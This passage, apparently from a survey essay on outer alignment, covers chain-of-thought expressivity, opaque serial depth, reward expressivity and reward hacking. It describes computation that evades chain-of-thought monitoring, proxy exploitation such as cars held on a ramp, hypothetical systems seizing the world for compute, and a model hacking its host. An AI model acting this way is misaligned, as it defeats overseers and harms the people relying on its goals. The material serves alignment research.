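The positive results come from making the transformer imitate a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. Each token the transformer writes records one step of the machine. To find the symbol at the machine's current position, the transformer adds up all the machine's earlier moves, finds the last time the machine was at that position, and looks up what the machine wrote there. Merrill and Sabharwal's construction uses an idealised form of attention and a slightly modified architecture.

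We can prove without any conjecture that written steps let a transformer solve more problems. Simulating one pass over n tokens takes roughly n² time. Complexity theorists proved in the 1960s that some problems need more time than that but can be solved in n³ time, and a transformer with about n³ written steps can solve them. No one has yet proved that particular tasks, such as the cups, can't be solved in a single pass.

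*A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran, 2026) shows that once the number of steps is at least n, the input length in tokens, raising it to any power above 1 lets transformers solve strictly more problems. For instance, some problem is solvable with about n^1.01 steps but not with any constant multiple of n. The proof doesn't identify an everyday task of this kind. The number of steps can also be impractical. A general method for deciding whether one point in a network leads to another takes about n² steps, or 100 million for an input of 10,000 tokens.

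### Serial computation that nobody can read

Written steps also matter for safety. If a task needs a long chain of dependent steps and the model has to write them down, an overseer can read them and may notice bad reasoning. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) measures how much a model can do without writing anything readable. It breaks the model's computation into simple gates and finds the longest path that does not pass through an interpretable point, such as a written token. Adding four numbers, for example, contributes a depth of two, because the circuit can add them in pairs and then add the two sums.

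Google's Gemma 3 models have a calculated circuit depth of at most 4,490 for the version with about a billion weights and 11,662 for the version with 27 billion. These are upper bounds, since a shallower circuit might compute the same function. Unlike membership in TC0, each figure applies to a particular model at a particular text length.

Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, use different gates, so their figures are not directly comparable. They also set stricter rules for what counts as interpretable. The model must have learned to produce those outputs by imitating material people can understand, engineers must not have added outputs without such a meaning, and they must not have changed the model to treat its outputs as another kind of data. For a standard transformer, the depth is roughly:

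L · (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17)

Here L is the number of layers, d is the length of the list of numbers at each position, S is the text length in tokens, and the brackets mean rounding up. With L = 100, d = 8,192 and S = 131,072, the depth is 100 · (52 + 17 + 17) = 8,600. Doubling d adds 400 to the depth and doubling S adds 100, but doubling L doubles the depth.

Sheffield and colleagues found no depth above 17,000 in open-weight models that write their reasoning as text, and depth in such models has grown slowly. Depth could increase quickly if developers switched to latent reasoning, where a model feeds its internal numbers back into itself without turning them into text. A thousand such steps would raise the depth in the example from 8,600 to 8.6 million.

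The result can depend heavily on what counts as interpretable. DiffusionGemma is a Google model that repeatedly revises a whole block of text. Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) calculate in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* that its depth is up to 28.6 times that of the corresponding ordinary Gemma model if nobody can interpret its intermediate states, but only 1.1 times if people can.

Depth also doesn't measure whether the written steps make sense. Sheffield and colleagues wanted a measure that developers could calculate before training, so their rules count a chain of thought as interpretable even if ordinary training has turned it into gibberish. The chain of thought of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is much harder to monitor than those of earlier OpenAI models, and Sheffield and colleagues think greater depth may be part of the reason. But OpenAI's chief scientist has said that Astra's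 depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's, and the cause remains unclear.

### Representable but hard to learn

Parity is well within TC0, yet transformers have great difficulty learning it. *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (2026) recounts a 2020 proof that transformers can't compute parity if each attention mechanism attends to just one position. Real transformers spread their attention over many positions, and researchers have built one of this kind by hand that computes parity, but they couldn't produce it by training.

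*Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (Hahn and Rofin, 2024) explains transformers' difficulty with some functions by their average sensitivity, the number of input bits that would change the answer if flipped one at a time, averaged over all inputs. On 100-bit inputs, parity has an average sensitivity of 100, because flipping any bit changes the answer. The average sensitivity is 1 for "what is the first bit?" and about 8 for "are most of the bits on?", which transformers learn well.

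They prove that if a transformer's sensitivity grows in proportion to the input length, then on long enough inputs even a tiny random change to its weights alters its outputs substantially. For parity, with the answers coded as −1 and 1, the expected squared change approaches 1, which is as large as the squared error of a model that always outputs 0. The good weights therefore lie in a very narrow minimum of the loss, which gradient descent has trouble finding. Weights that are even slightly off will fail once the input is long enough.

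Hahn and Rofin trained transformers on inputs of 4 to 30 bits. As the inputs grew longer, the loss minimum for parity became steadily narrower, while the minima for less sensitive functions hardly changed. They also generated random functions of 10 bits and trained transformers on only 128, 256 or 512 of the 1,024 possible inputs. The functions the models learned were less sensitive than the true ones. So when several functions fit the data, transformers favour those that are less sensitive to small changes in the input.

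Written steps solve this problem too. If the model writes the running parity after each bit, every step depends only on the previous result and the next bit, so each step's sensitivity stays constant. The loss minimum remained wide even for inputs of about 300 bits. A chain of thought can therefore also help with tasks that a single pass can represent. Bavandpour, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers*, find that sensitivity also grows in proportion to length for multiplication and for finding a median, both in TC0.

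The theory is limited to very long inputs and the shape of the loss, so it doesn't cover the path that training takes. It also applies only to transformers in which every position can see the whole input, which isn't true of most language models. Ordinary language may rarely be as sensitive as parity, though a sentence with thirty nested negations would be.

### When a model can't tell right answers from wrong ones

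Kalai and colleagues connect limited model classes to false statements by language models. Their trigram example has exactly one valid answer to each prompt, but they also prove a bound for prompts with several valid answers, including "I don't know". It rests on the idea that any language model can double as a classifier that accepts answers to which the model gives a high enough probability. The test for this classifier contains equal shares of valid answers from the training distribution and random wrong answers. If opt is the lowest error rate that any model in the class can achieve on this test, then:

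rate of wrong answers ≥ 2 · opt − (most valid answers to any prompt)/(fewest wrong answers to any prompt) − δ

Suppose opt is 20%, δ is 1%, and each prompt has 364 wrong answers and two valid ones (the correct answer and "I don't know"). Then a model from this class must give wrong answers at least 38% of the time.

The term δ measures calibration as the difference between the total probability the model gives to the answers it accepts and the probability the training data give to those answers. Training on the log loss tends to make δ small, because a model with a large δ could lower its loss by rescaling these probabilities. A model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors, but its δ is large if the training data usually give an answer. The errors therefore come from combining a weak model class with a loss that rewards matching the data. Kalai and colleagues point out that a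 program that used a database and a calculator, and answered "I don't know" to everything else, would never make things up.

A larger class can reduce opt, but it cannot supply facts missing from the training data. People's birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can learn only those in its data. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect a model trained only to predict text to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The share of facts that appear once is an estimate of how many are missing from the data.

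Later training could teach the model to say when it doesn't know, but many tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing always gives a higher score on average. Kalai and colleagues propose deducting points for wrong answers and stating the penalty in the question. With a penalty of 9 points, a model that is 80% sure would score 0.8 − 0.2 · 9 = −1 on average by answering, so it would do better to say it doesn't know.

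### Honesty and following intent

These theorems concern tasks with an exactly defined right answer, so they don't show that a transformer can't represent honesty. What they imply for honesty depends on how we define it. If an honest model must give the true answer to every question, no model qualifies, because some questions are intractable and others concern facts missing from its data. If it only has to avoid claims it has no good grounds for, even a weak class can contain an honest model, since a model can always answer "I don't know". Being useful as well is harder, because the model must then distinguish its reliable answers from its unreliable ones.

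The theorems don't rule out following a user's intent either, but missing information can make it impossible for a model of any size, as with the trigram model. Suppose 70% of the people who type "clean up this folder" want the files sorted, and 30% want the old ones deleted. If their folders contain the same files, a model that sees only the request and the files will be wrong at least 30% of the time, unless it can ask what the user meant.

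## If the model class is unlimited, is there always an aligned loss?

If the model class contains every function, an aligned loss exists as long as at least one function behaves as we want. Call that function f*. Give every possible input x a weight p(x) above zero, with the weights adding up to 1, and define the loss as a distance from f*:

L(f) = the sum of p(x) over all inputs x where f(x) ≠ f*(x)

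The target f* has a loss of zero. Any other function disagrees with it somewhere, so its loss is higher. So f* is the only global minimiser, and the loss is outer aligned at optimum. If several behaviours are acceptable, we can assign a loss of 0 to every acceptable function and 1 to all others.

The same trick works for many agents. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) gives an agent a reward of +1 for taking the action the target policy would take, and −1 for any other action. This makes the target policy optimal if it needs no memory and always acts the same way in the same situation. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, call the problem "rather trivial" on this reading.

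The aligned loss exists trivially because it already contains the desired behaviour, f*. For a task whose input is twenty on/off switches, the loss has to store over a million right answers, and anyone who had that table could use it instead of training a model. For most tasks people want AI to do, nobody can write the table. Engineers therefore use losses they can compute without knowing f*, such as rewards for single steps or people's choices between two answers. These losses have restricted forms, and enlarging the model class does not remove the restrictions.

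### Rewards for single steps

An agent trained by reinforcement learning tries actions and receives rewards. The reward is usually Markov, meaning it depends only on the latest step: the state the agent was in, its action and perhaps the state that followed. The agent maximises its expected return. The return is the sum of its rewards, usually with each reward multiplied by a discount factor γ below 1 once for every step that came before it.

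*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) examines which tasks a designer can convey through a Markov reward. It considers three kinds of task: a set of acceptable policies, all of which should be optimal while no other policy is; a ranking of policies from better to worse; and a ranking of trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions. One such ranking of trajectories is "reach the goal safely within thirty steps, or at least reach the halfway point within twenty". For each kind, Abel and colleagues prove that there are some tasks that no Markov reward can express.

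Their main example is a version of exclusive or. Suppose a robot walks back and forth between two rooms, each with a red and a blue button, and presses one button on every visit. We want it to press red in one room and blue in the other, but we don't mind which room gets which colour. The state is the room the robot is in, and the policy fixes one button for each room.

Each button adds a fixed amount to the return, whatever the robot presses in the other room. If V is a policy's return, with the first room's button listed first, then:

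V(red, blue) + V(blue, red) = V(red, red) + V(blue, blue)

If both wanted policies have the highest possible return, V*, both sides equal 2V*. Neither term on the right can exceed V*, so both unwanted policies must be optimal too. Abel and colleagues show that changing the discount factor or how actions lead from state to state doesn't help.

A designer who only needs an outer aligned reward can avoid this problem. Hubinger's definition requires every optimal policy to be acceptable, but it does not require every acceptable policy to be optimal. She can pick one of the two wanted policies and reward only that one:

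| First room | Second room | Wanted? | Points per lap: red in the first room, blue in the second | Points per lap: pressing a different button from last time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Red | No | 1 | 0 |
| Red | Blue | Yes | 2 | 2 |
| Blue | Red | Yes | 0 | 2 |
| Blue | Blue | No | 1 | 0 |

The first reward is outer aligned over all policies, but it ranks "blue, then red", the other wanted policy, last. If the model class lacks "red, then blue", training will choose an unwanted policy even when "blue, then red" is available. The second reward ranks all four policies correctly, but it is not Markov unless the state also records the last button.

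Abel and colleagues also consider a weaker requirement: every acceptable policy must have a higher return than every unacceptable one, but the acceptable policies' returns may differ. If only "blue, blue" is unacceptable, giving a point for each red button meets this requirement, because the totals are 2, 1, 1 and 0. For exclusive or, even the weaker requirement can't be met. The two wanted policies' returns have the same sum as the two unwanted policies' returns, so the wanted policies can't both have higher returns than both unwanted ones.

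When the environment is known, a fast algorithm can find a suitable reward or establish that none exists. Abel and colleagues ran it on randomly chosen sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no suitable reward, and the share of such sets grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. They also proved that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them. A designer who doesn't know which environment the agent will be in may therefore be unable to choose a suitable reward.

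### Several objectives, risk and keeping options open

Skalse and Abate require a reward to rank all policies correctly, not only to have the right optimum, because training in a complex environment rarely finds the best policy and might return a mediocre one. They show that Markov rewards can't give such a ranking for most tasks of three common types.

The first type is tasks with several objectives. A single Markov reward can reproduce a policy ranking based on several rewards only if a fixed weighted sum of those rewards gives the same ranking. This excludes putting safety strictly before speed, maximising one reward while keeping another above a threshold, and judging a policy by the reward it does worst on.

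Suppose a delivery robot takes ten parcels each day to one of two villages, and we want the worse-served village to receive as many as possible on average. If the robot goes north with probability p, the villages receive an average of 10p and 10(1 − p) parcels a day, so p should be 1/2. With a reward of n for a trip north and s for a trip south, the robot's average reward is np + s(1 − p). If n and s are equal, every value of p is optimal, including p = 1, which never serves the south. If they differ, always visiting the village with the higher reward is the only optimal policy. So no Markov reward makes the fair policy the only optimal one. Rewarding the target action doesn't work here because the target policy is random.

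Risk aversion causes a different difficulty, because a sensible choice can depend on what the agent has already earned. Suppose we value a total at its square root, so each extra point matters less. An agent with nothing should prefer 5 points for certain to a 50% chance of 11, since √5 is about 2.24 and half of √11 is about 1.66. An agent that already has 100 points should gamble, since the gamble is worth about 10.27 and the safe option about 10.25. A Markov reward is the same in both cases unless the state includes the total so far.

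Skalse and Abate prove a general version. If γ is at least 0.5 and two Markov rewards rank all conceivable trajectories in the same way, then one return is the other multiplied by a positive constant, plus another constant. Replacing one reward with the other therefore doesn't make an agent more cautious. A designer can get around the theorem in particular environments, such as one in which the agent can reach each state by only one route, but she has to know the environment in detail.

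Skalse and Abate call their third type of task modal. A modal task, such as "always be able to return to the start", concerns what the agent could do as well as what it does. A robot with this task might become unable to return by entering the cellar in one house, or by stepping onto the balcony in another. An ordinary reward can penalise the right places in any single house, but no ordinary reward does so in every house. The same limit applies to every modal task that really depends on what is possible.

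Engineers can still train agents for many of these tasks by changing the form of the objective. Specialised algorithms exist for strict priorities, constraints and some kinds of risk. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) shows that a reward with several components can characterise any set of deterministic policies. In the two-room example, we could count red and blue presses separately and require at least one of each per lap.

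No form of objective is best for everything, however. Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, compare 17 forms by the policy rankings they can produce. For instance, linear temporal logic uses formulas such as "eventually reach the goal and never touch lava", while reward machines add a small memory to the reward. Each can express a task that the other cannot. The most expressive option is to rank the policies directly, which is the trivial answer again. Subramani and colleagues suspect that none of the most expressive forms is practical to optimise in general.

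### The reward hypothesis

These results seem to contradict the computer scientist Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, which holds that we can think of all goals and purposes as maximising the expected sum of a reward signal. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) treat a goal as a set of preferences between probability distributions over finite histories of what the agent observes and does. On their reading, the hypothesis holds for Markov rewards exactly when these preferences satisfy five axioms.

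| Axiom | Requirement | A goal that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | We can compare any two prospects, though we may be indifferent | Refusing to rank justice against mercy |
| Transitivity | If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C | Preferring A to B, B to C and C to A |
| Independence | Mixing two prospects with the same third one leaves their ranking unchanged | Maximising deliveries under a limit on average accidents |
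| Continuity | If B ranks between A and C, some mix of A and C is exactly as good as B | Strict priority for safety over speed |
| Temporal γ-indifference | A first step t multiplies the strength of later preferences by γ(t), between 0 and 1 | Pressing different buttons in the two rooms |

To see why the delivery goal breaks independence, suppose the accident rate may not exceed 1%. Plan A delivers 5 parcels an hour with a 1% accident rate, and plan B delivers 9 with a 2% rate. B exceeds the limit, so we prefer A. Now mix each plan equally with staying at home, which delivers nothing and causes no accidents. The mix with A delivers 2.5 parcels an hour with a 0.5% accident rate, and the mix with B delivers 4.5 with a 1% rate. Both are within the limit, so we now prefer the mix with B because it delivers more.

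The first four axioms are the standard conditions for expected utility theory. They guarantee a utility u for whole histories such that better prospects have higher average utility. The reward for each step can then be the amount by which that step changes u. This already makes the hypothesis true, but the reward may depend on everything that has happened so far. The fifth axiom removes the need for memory. If history h follows a first step t, then:

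u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t) · u(h)

The multiplier γ(t) is never negative, so a first step can weaken a later preference but can't reverse it. In the two rooms, the first press does reverse the preference, since we want blue after red and red after blue. A reward for switching buttons works because it depends on the previous press as well as the current one.

Bowling and colleagues therefore explain the counterexamples without refuting them. Whether the hypothesis is true of human goals depends on whether those goals satisfy the axioms, and their proof doesn't settle that. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls the hypothesis a dogma because writing a reward implicitly rules out goals that can't be compared or measured on one scale. Bowling and colleagues note that people's choices often violate the usual axioms of rationality, but reply that a goal is distinct from the behaviour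 of someone pursuing it. That reply is less helpful to engineers who learn a reward from people's choices, because those choices are their only evidence of the goal.

### Preferences that form a cycle

RLHF and DPO usually use the Bradley–Terry model to turn differences in reward into predicted choices. Suppose response A beats response B, B beats response C, and C beats A, each two thirds of the time. Such a cycle can arise even if each person's preferences are consistent. If equal numbers of people rank the responses A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, the group's choices have these frequencies.

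No scores can reproduce these cyclic preferences. Each score is added once and subtracted once around the cycle, so the three score differences sum to zero. The logistic loss is strictly convex in the difference, so if each pair comes up equally often, the average loss is lowest when all three differences are zero. The model therefore gives A, B and C equal scores and predicts a 50% chance of either outcome in each comparison. Its average loss is log 2, or about 0.693, while a model with a separate probability for each pair could reach 0.637. A larger reward model won't close this gap, since the score for each response was already unrestricted.

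Equal scores seem fair here, because the group has no overall favourite, but the fitted scores depend on which pairs engineers compare. If they compare only A with B and B with C, A scores log 2 higher than B, and B scores log 2 higher than C. The model then predicts that A will beat C 80% of the time, when in fact C wins two thirds of the time. RLHF with equal scores would leave the starting policy unchanged, whereas these scores would push it towards A.

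A model with a separate probability for each pair can represent the cycle, but those probabilities don't determine which response to give. Someone still has to choose a rule for that, and people can reasonably disagree about the rule.

### Human judgement as the target

Imitation lets us train towards behaviour that nobody can write down but people can demonstrate. The loss then measures distance from the demonstrated behaviour. Imitative amplification tries to extend this to tasks too hard for one person by using HCH, an idealised tree of humans, as the target. Hubinger argued for it over approval-based amplification and debate on the grounds that we know what its optimum is.

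To make it harder for models to win approval through manipulation, the human could write an answer first and then rate how close the model's answer comes. In principle this turns approval into imitation. Hubinger doubted that it would work, since reading the model's answer could still influence how the human thinks about the rating.

William Saunders objected that the difference between the methods was less clear-cut. The humans in HCH could search through possible texts for the one that the tree most approved of, and HCH would then contain the same dangerous optimisation that Hubinger wanted to avoid. Hubinger argued that we can tell the humans not to do such things, for example by forbidding them to run arbitrary programs. Saunders thought that finding instructions that keep HCH safe and still let it do difficult work could require a lot more alignment research.

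He added that engineers can restrict the other methods too. Debaters might have to choose from a fixed list of sentences or quote directly from texts that people wrote, and a sceptical judge could reject anything the judge didn't understand. Saunders still expected imitation to be safer for problems that people can break into parts without such a search, but he worried that many problems can't be solved that way.

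HCH might also be vulnerable to a harmful message, such as a misleading philosophical argument or a blackmail threat. A human corrupted by such a message could pass it on to others in the tree. Showing each human only a small amount of information would leave less room for such messages. But one participant in the discussion doubted that a tree restricted in this way could do complex tasks without running arbitrary programs, and Hubinger was also sceptical that it could do much. He thought carefully instructed humans were more likely to produce an HCH that was too weak to compete with other AI systems than one that was misaligned.

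Hubinger seems right that a tree of people is easier to reason about than perfect play in a debate. But we can know how HCH is built without knowing what answers it would give, and nobody can run the full tree to check them. The imitation loss has a known minimiser by construction, as does the distance from f*, so all the difficulty lies in whether the target is good.

### Prediction

In an overview of 11 proposals, Hubinger judged two plans that rely on prediction to be probably outer misaligned, even though a prediction loss seems to avoid this difficulty because the world supplies the right answers. The first, STEM AI, would work only on science and engineering problems. The second, microscope AI, would be a predictor whose internal workings people study to learn what it has discovered.

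His reason was that the best possible predictor might reason from a universal prior, which assigns a starting probability to every program that could be producing the data, with higher probabilities for shorter programs. Some of these programs may simulate worlds with intelligent inhabitants. If the inhabitants realised that someone was using their program to make predictions, they could predict accurately for a while and then distort the predictions to gain influence. Researchers call a prior with this problem malign.

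Lukas Finnveden disagrees in *Prediction can be Outer Aligned at Optimum*. Imitating people means predicting what they would do and then doing it, so if prediction were outer misaligned for this reason, imitative amplification would be too, but he thinks neither is. Different universal priors make different predictions, and one whose answers are distorted to gain power predicts worse than one whose answers aren't. It therefore fails Hubinger's test, which requires optimal loss on everything the model encounters. He argues that a model that answers every scientific question correctly has no freedom to work against us. Finnveden concludes that a malign prior is a problem of inner alignment, since it resembles a trained model that behaves well until deployment.

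Rohin Shah agreed about the prior but still expected STEM AI to fail the definition, because if the objective is to do the best possible science, the optimal system would take over the world to get more computers and laboratories. Finnveden replied that this depends on how we define the optimum. A system that minimises its total future loss might gain by arranging to receive easier questions. If the optimum is instead to answer correctly whatever question comes up, an optimal plan can't include wrong answers. He set aside any influence the model might have other than through its answers.

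Finnveden makes an exception for predictions that affect what happens. Suppose savers withdraw their money if a model predicts that their bank will fail, and leave it in otherwise. Both "it will fail" and "it will survive" then come true, so both get a perfect score. Hubinger's definition covers all optimal models, so it requires both predictions to be acceptable. A model might also score best by making the world easier to predict, and Finnveden notes that a world in which everyone is dead is quite predictable. A loss that measures distance from f* avoids both problems because f* is fixed before the model answers.

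The right answers are also hard to define for a model trained on ordinary text. In chess, a program can check who won. When people label images, the right label for a new image is the one they would have given it. But a language model can receive prompts that nobody has ever written, so there is no actual text that follows them. Finnveden considers defining the right continuation by a universal prior, by how people would generalise from the text, or by the texts that would exist if random quantum events had made history turn out slightly differently. He prefers the last, though he admits it is contrived.

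Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, replied that prediction isn't a well-defined optimisation problem until someone fixes a prior or a distribution. Besides choosing a loss such as squared error, we need to know which outcomes to average it over. Given the numbers 2, 4 and 8, for example, the best prediction might be 16 under a prior that favours doubling and 14 under one that favours quadratic formulas. Demski would therefore ask whether a particular prior and loss are outer aligned together, and the answer for a universal prior may be no.

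Under Finnveden's definition, the correct prediction is whichever number actually comes next. Demski accepted that prediction is outer aligned in that sense, but thought saying so could mislead. During training, engineers have only past data, so they can't compute the loss in the definition. If they could predict a model's future behaviour well enough, they could penalise it during training for any betrayal it would later commit. In Demski's view, calling prediction outer aligned therefore makes the whole inner alignment problem part of what "prediction" means.

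## Does a larger model class make a given loss harder to align?

Enlarging a model class can turn an aligned loss into a misaligned one, or the reverse, as the four-model table showed. Ofer, a commenter on Hubinger's 2020 post, went much further, arguing that if we consider all possible programs, no loss that depends only on outputs can be outer aligned at optimum.

### Same outputs, different side effects

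Ofer's argument has four steps:

1. For any model M with the lowest possible loss, there is another model, M′, that works exactly like M except that it first does something harmful. It might hack the operating system of its computer, or commit a "mind crime", which means mistreating minds that exist only inside a computation.
2. M and M′ give the same output for every input.
3. The loss depends only on outputs, so M′ also has the lowest possible loss.
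4. M′ is not trying to do what we want.

So if a loss has any optimal model, it also has a misaligned one.

The argument treats models as programs, whereas Hubinger's definition treats them as functions, and as functions M and M′ are identical. Whether M′ exists as a separate model therefore depends on what the programs in the class can do besides compute an answer. A straight-line classifier can only compute its answer, whatever its weights, while a large network may have room for computations that don't affect its answer. On this argument, a larger class makes a loss harder to align because M′ needs the spare capacity. But a forward pass is just arithmetic, so M′ could hack its computer only if it also had access to tools or if the software running it had a flaw.

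Ofer later added an exception for losses that depend on something besides the output, such as those with a regularisation term, which penalises some property of the model itself. Suppose the loss is the error rate plus one billionth for every step of computation. If M makes no errors in 100,000 steps, its loss is 0.0001. If M′ needs 20,000 more steps to do its harm, its loss is 0.00012, and it is no longer optimal. However, among programs that give the right answers, the penalty favours the one that takes the fewest steps, and that program could also be harmful.

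Hubinger denied that M and M′ have the same outputs, because he counts every channel as output. He also said that the ways a model can hack a loss are part of the loss's specification, so a security hole is an outer alignment failure. This reply answers Ofer only if the loss also scores the extra channels. If training only compares the model's text with the right answer, M′ still has the lowest loss. A mind crime might not show up on any channel.

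Lukas Finnveden would accept that M′ is optimal but would not count its side effects against the loss. He prefers to ignore side channels, meaning any influence a model has except through its answers, when deciding whether a loss is outer aligned. Suppose some string of text would drive the researchers who read it mad and make them hand control of the world to GPT-3. A model that predicts every word correctly can't print that string unless it is the right continuation. *Prediction can be Outer Aligned at Optimum* concedes that a definition based on outputs is hard to apply to microscope AI, where people study the model's internal structure.

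Rohin Shah disliked both ways of deciding which channels count. If all channels count, he argued, M′ can achieve a lower loss than M, because a system that took over the world could give itself only inputs whose answers it knew and so get zero loss. If only the answers count, and no answer can do harm, the system is safe whatever it is trying to do, and calling it aligned seems to miss the point.

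Shah asked whether the loss for an image classifier would still be outer aligned if someone swapped the labels for dogs and cats, or labelled people as gorillas. He thought the term meant very little if the answer was yes in both cases. If the answer was no, the ordinary loss wouldn't be outer aligned either, since someone could always improve its categories. Finnveden was inclined to call the bad classifier aligned but less useful, though he had some sympathy for the view that alignment doesn't apply to it.

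Finnveden and Shah came closer to agreeing about what training would do. Finnveden imagined that choosing a label X always slightly raises a model's loss on the current question but makes the next ten questions easy. Choosing X lowers the total loss, but gradient descent adjusts the weights against X each time the model chooses it, so he expected the model to learn to avoid X. Shah thought this was probably right for plain gradient descent, but that the opposite could happen when engineers adjust settings such as the learning rate by comparing whole training runs. Finnveden agreed that a robot trained by reinforcement learning would have an incentive to influence its future tasks.

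### Rewards that never disagree

In Ofer's argument, the harmful model only matches the good one. In reward hacking, a model scores better on an imperfect reward, the proxy, and does worse by the true reward, which stands for what people want. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask when this is impossible. Let J₁(π) and J₂(π) be a policy π's expected returns under two rewards. The pair of rewards is *hackable* on a set of policies if the set contains two policies, π and π′, such that:

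J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Otherwise the pair is *unhackable*, so an improvement by one reward never makes things worse by the other. Ties don't count as disagreements.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. It earns a fixed reward for each room it cleans and has eight possible plans, from cleaning nothing to cleaning all three rooms.

| True reward (attic, bedroom, kitchen) | Proxy | Hackable? | Disagreement |
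|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | No | None |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Yes | Attic alone against bedroom and kitchen |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | No | None |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Yes | Kitchen alone against attic and bedroom |

If we allow the robot to act at random, the class of policies grows and the first pair becomes hackable too, even though the rewards are the same. Cleaning only the kitchen earns a true reward of 1 and a proxy reward of 0. Cleaning only the attic, and only half the time, earns 0.5 on average under both. The second policy is better by the proxy and worse by the true reward.

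Two rewards are hackable if some change of policy raises the return under one and lowers it under the other. Skalse and colleagues prove that, in any environment with finitely many states and actions, every pair of Markov rewards is hackable on the set of all stochastic policies unless one reward gives every policy the same return or both rank all policies in the same order.

The proof is simplest for an agent that can pick a policy at random at the start and stick to it. If neither reward is trivial and the pair is unhackable, some policy is best by both rewards and some policy is worst by both. Let π(λ) follow the best policy with probability λ and the worst one otherwise. Every policy π is exactly as good as some π(α) by the first reward and some π(β) by the second. If α and β differed, say with α = 0.4 and β = 0.6, then π(0.5) would be better than π by the first reward and worse by the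 second, and the pair would be hackable. So α must equal β for every policy, and the two rewards rank all policies identically.

The argument is different for policies that choose an action separately in each state. A policy's expected return is a sum of how often it takes each action in each state, weighted by the rewards, with later steps discounted. If two rewards rank policies differently, their weight vectors point in different directions, so some small change in behaviour raises one return and lowers the other. In the first row of the table, the robot could clean the attic 10 percentage points less often and the kitchen 20 points more often, which adds 0.1 to the true reward and takes 0.1 from the proxy.

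The theorem applies to any set that contains some policy together with all policies sufficiently similar to it. The set of policies whose return is close to the best and the set of almost deterministic policies both meet this condition, so restricting to either set does not avoid the problem.

If a finite set contains at least two policies that differ in how often they take some action, however, then every reward has a non-trivial partner that ranks the policies differently but is unhackable with it. We can find one by gradually changing the true reward until two policies that it ranked differently are tied. In the house with true rewards of 1, 1.5 and 2, we could lower the kitchen's reward from 2 to 1.5. The kitchen then ties with the bedroom, but no pair of plans has reversed order.

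A computer stores each weight in a fixed number of bits, so every real model class is finite and some unhackable proxy exists for it. This helps little, because the proxy may differ from the true reward only in a few ties between policies. Networks with billions of weights can also produce extremely similar policies, so most proxies that engineers would write down probably misorder some of them.

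Enlarging the set of policies can only make unhackability harder to achieve, since every pair of policies in the smaller set is also in the larger one. But it can make outer alignment easier, because outer alignment depends only on which policies are optimal. The reward pair in the last row of the table is hackable, yet if the robot can clean the whole house, doing so is the only optimal policy under the proxy and is also best under the true reward, so the proxy is outer aligned at optimum. If the robot's battery lasts only long enough to clean either the kitchen or the attic and bedroom, the proxy ranks the attic and bedroom, with a true reward of 2.5, above the kitchen, with a true reward of 3. The proxy is therefore not outer aligned in this smaller class.

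Unhackability is thus much stricter than alignment at optimum about the order of policies, but more lenient about ties. In the first row, a robot that never cleans the kitchen can get the highest proxy reward, so the proxy is not outer aligned, even though it is unhackable over the eight plans.

Skalse and colleagues say that their definition is arguably too strict. It counts a policy with a low proxy reward and a very high true reward as a disagreement, although an agent is unlikely to find such a policy. Their example is a robot that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes. They suggest ignoring small losses of true reward, or counting how many pairs of policies a proxy misorders. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the condition "clearly too restrictive" and argues that a definition of reward hacking needs a threshold, so that hacking has occurred only if the true reward falls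 below it.

Another way to make the condition achievable is to apply it to very few policies. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) considers two, a reference policy and the best policy under a repaired reward, and proves under its assumptions that the repaired and true rewards are unhackable on that pair. This is a useful check on the policy engineers would deploy, but it doesn't cover the policies that training might pass through.

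### Larger networks with flawed rewards

Even if a pair of rewards is hackable, training may never find the policies on which they disagree. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested how often training finds such policies in four simulations: road traffic, a city's response to COVID-19, insulin doses for a patient with type 1 diabetes, and the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote nine flawed proxy rewards, trained networks of different sizes on each, and measured the true reward. The largest networks had between a hundred and ten thousand times as many parameters as the smallest, depending on the simulation.

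| Simulation | Proxies tested | True reward fell in larger networks | Fell suddenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| COVID-19 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Insulin | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Riverraid | 2 | 0 | 0 |

In one traffic simulation, the network controls a few cars that join a highway from a ramp. The true goal includes short journeys, but the proxy rewards a high average speed. Small networks let their cars merge, which slows the highway traffic slightly. Above a certain size, the networks stop their cars on the ramp, which can raise the average speed. Suppose 20 cars are on the highway and one is waiting. If it merges and all 21 drive at 28 metres per second, the average speed is 28. If it stays on the ramp and the others drive at 30, the average over all 21 is about 28.6, but the waiting car never arrives.

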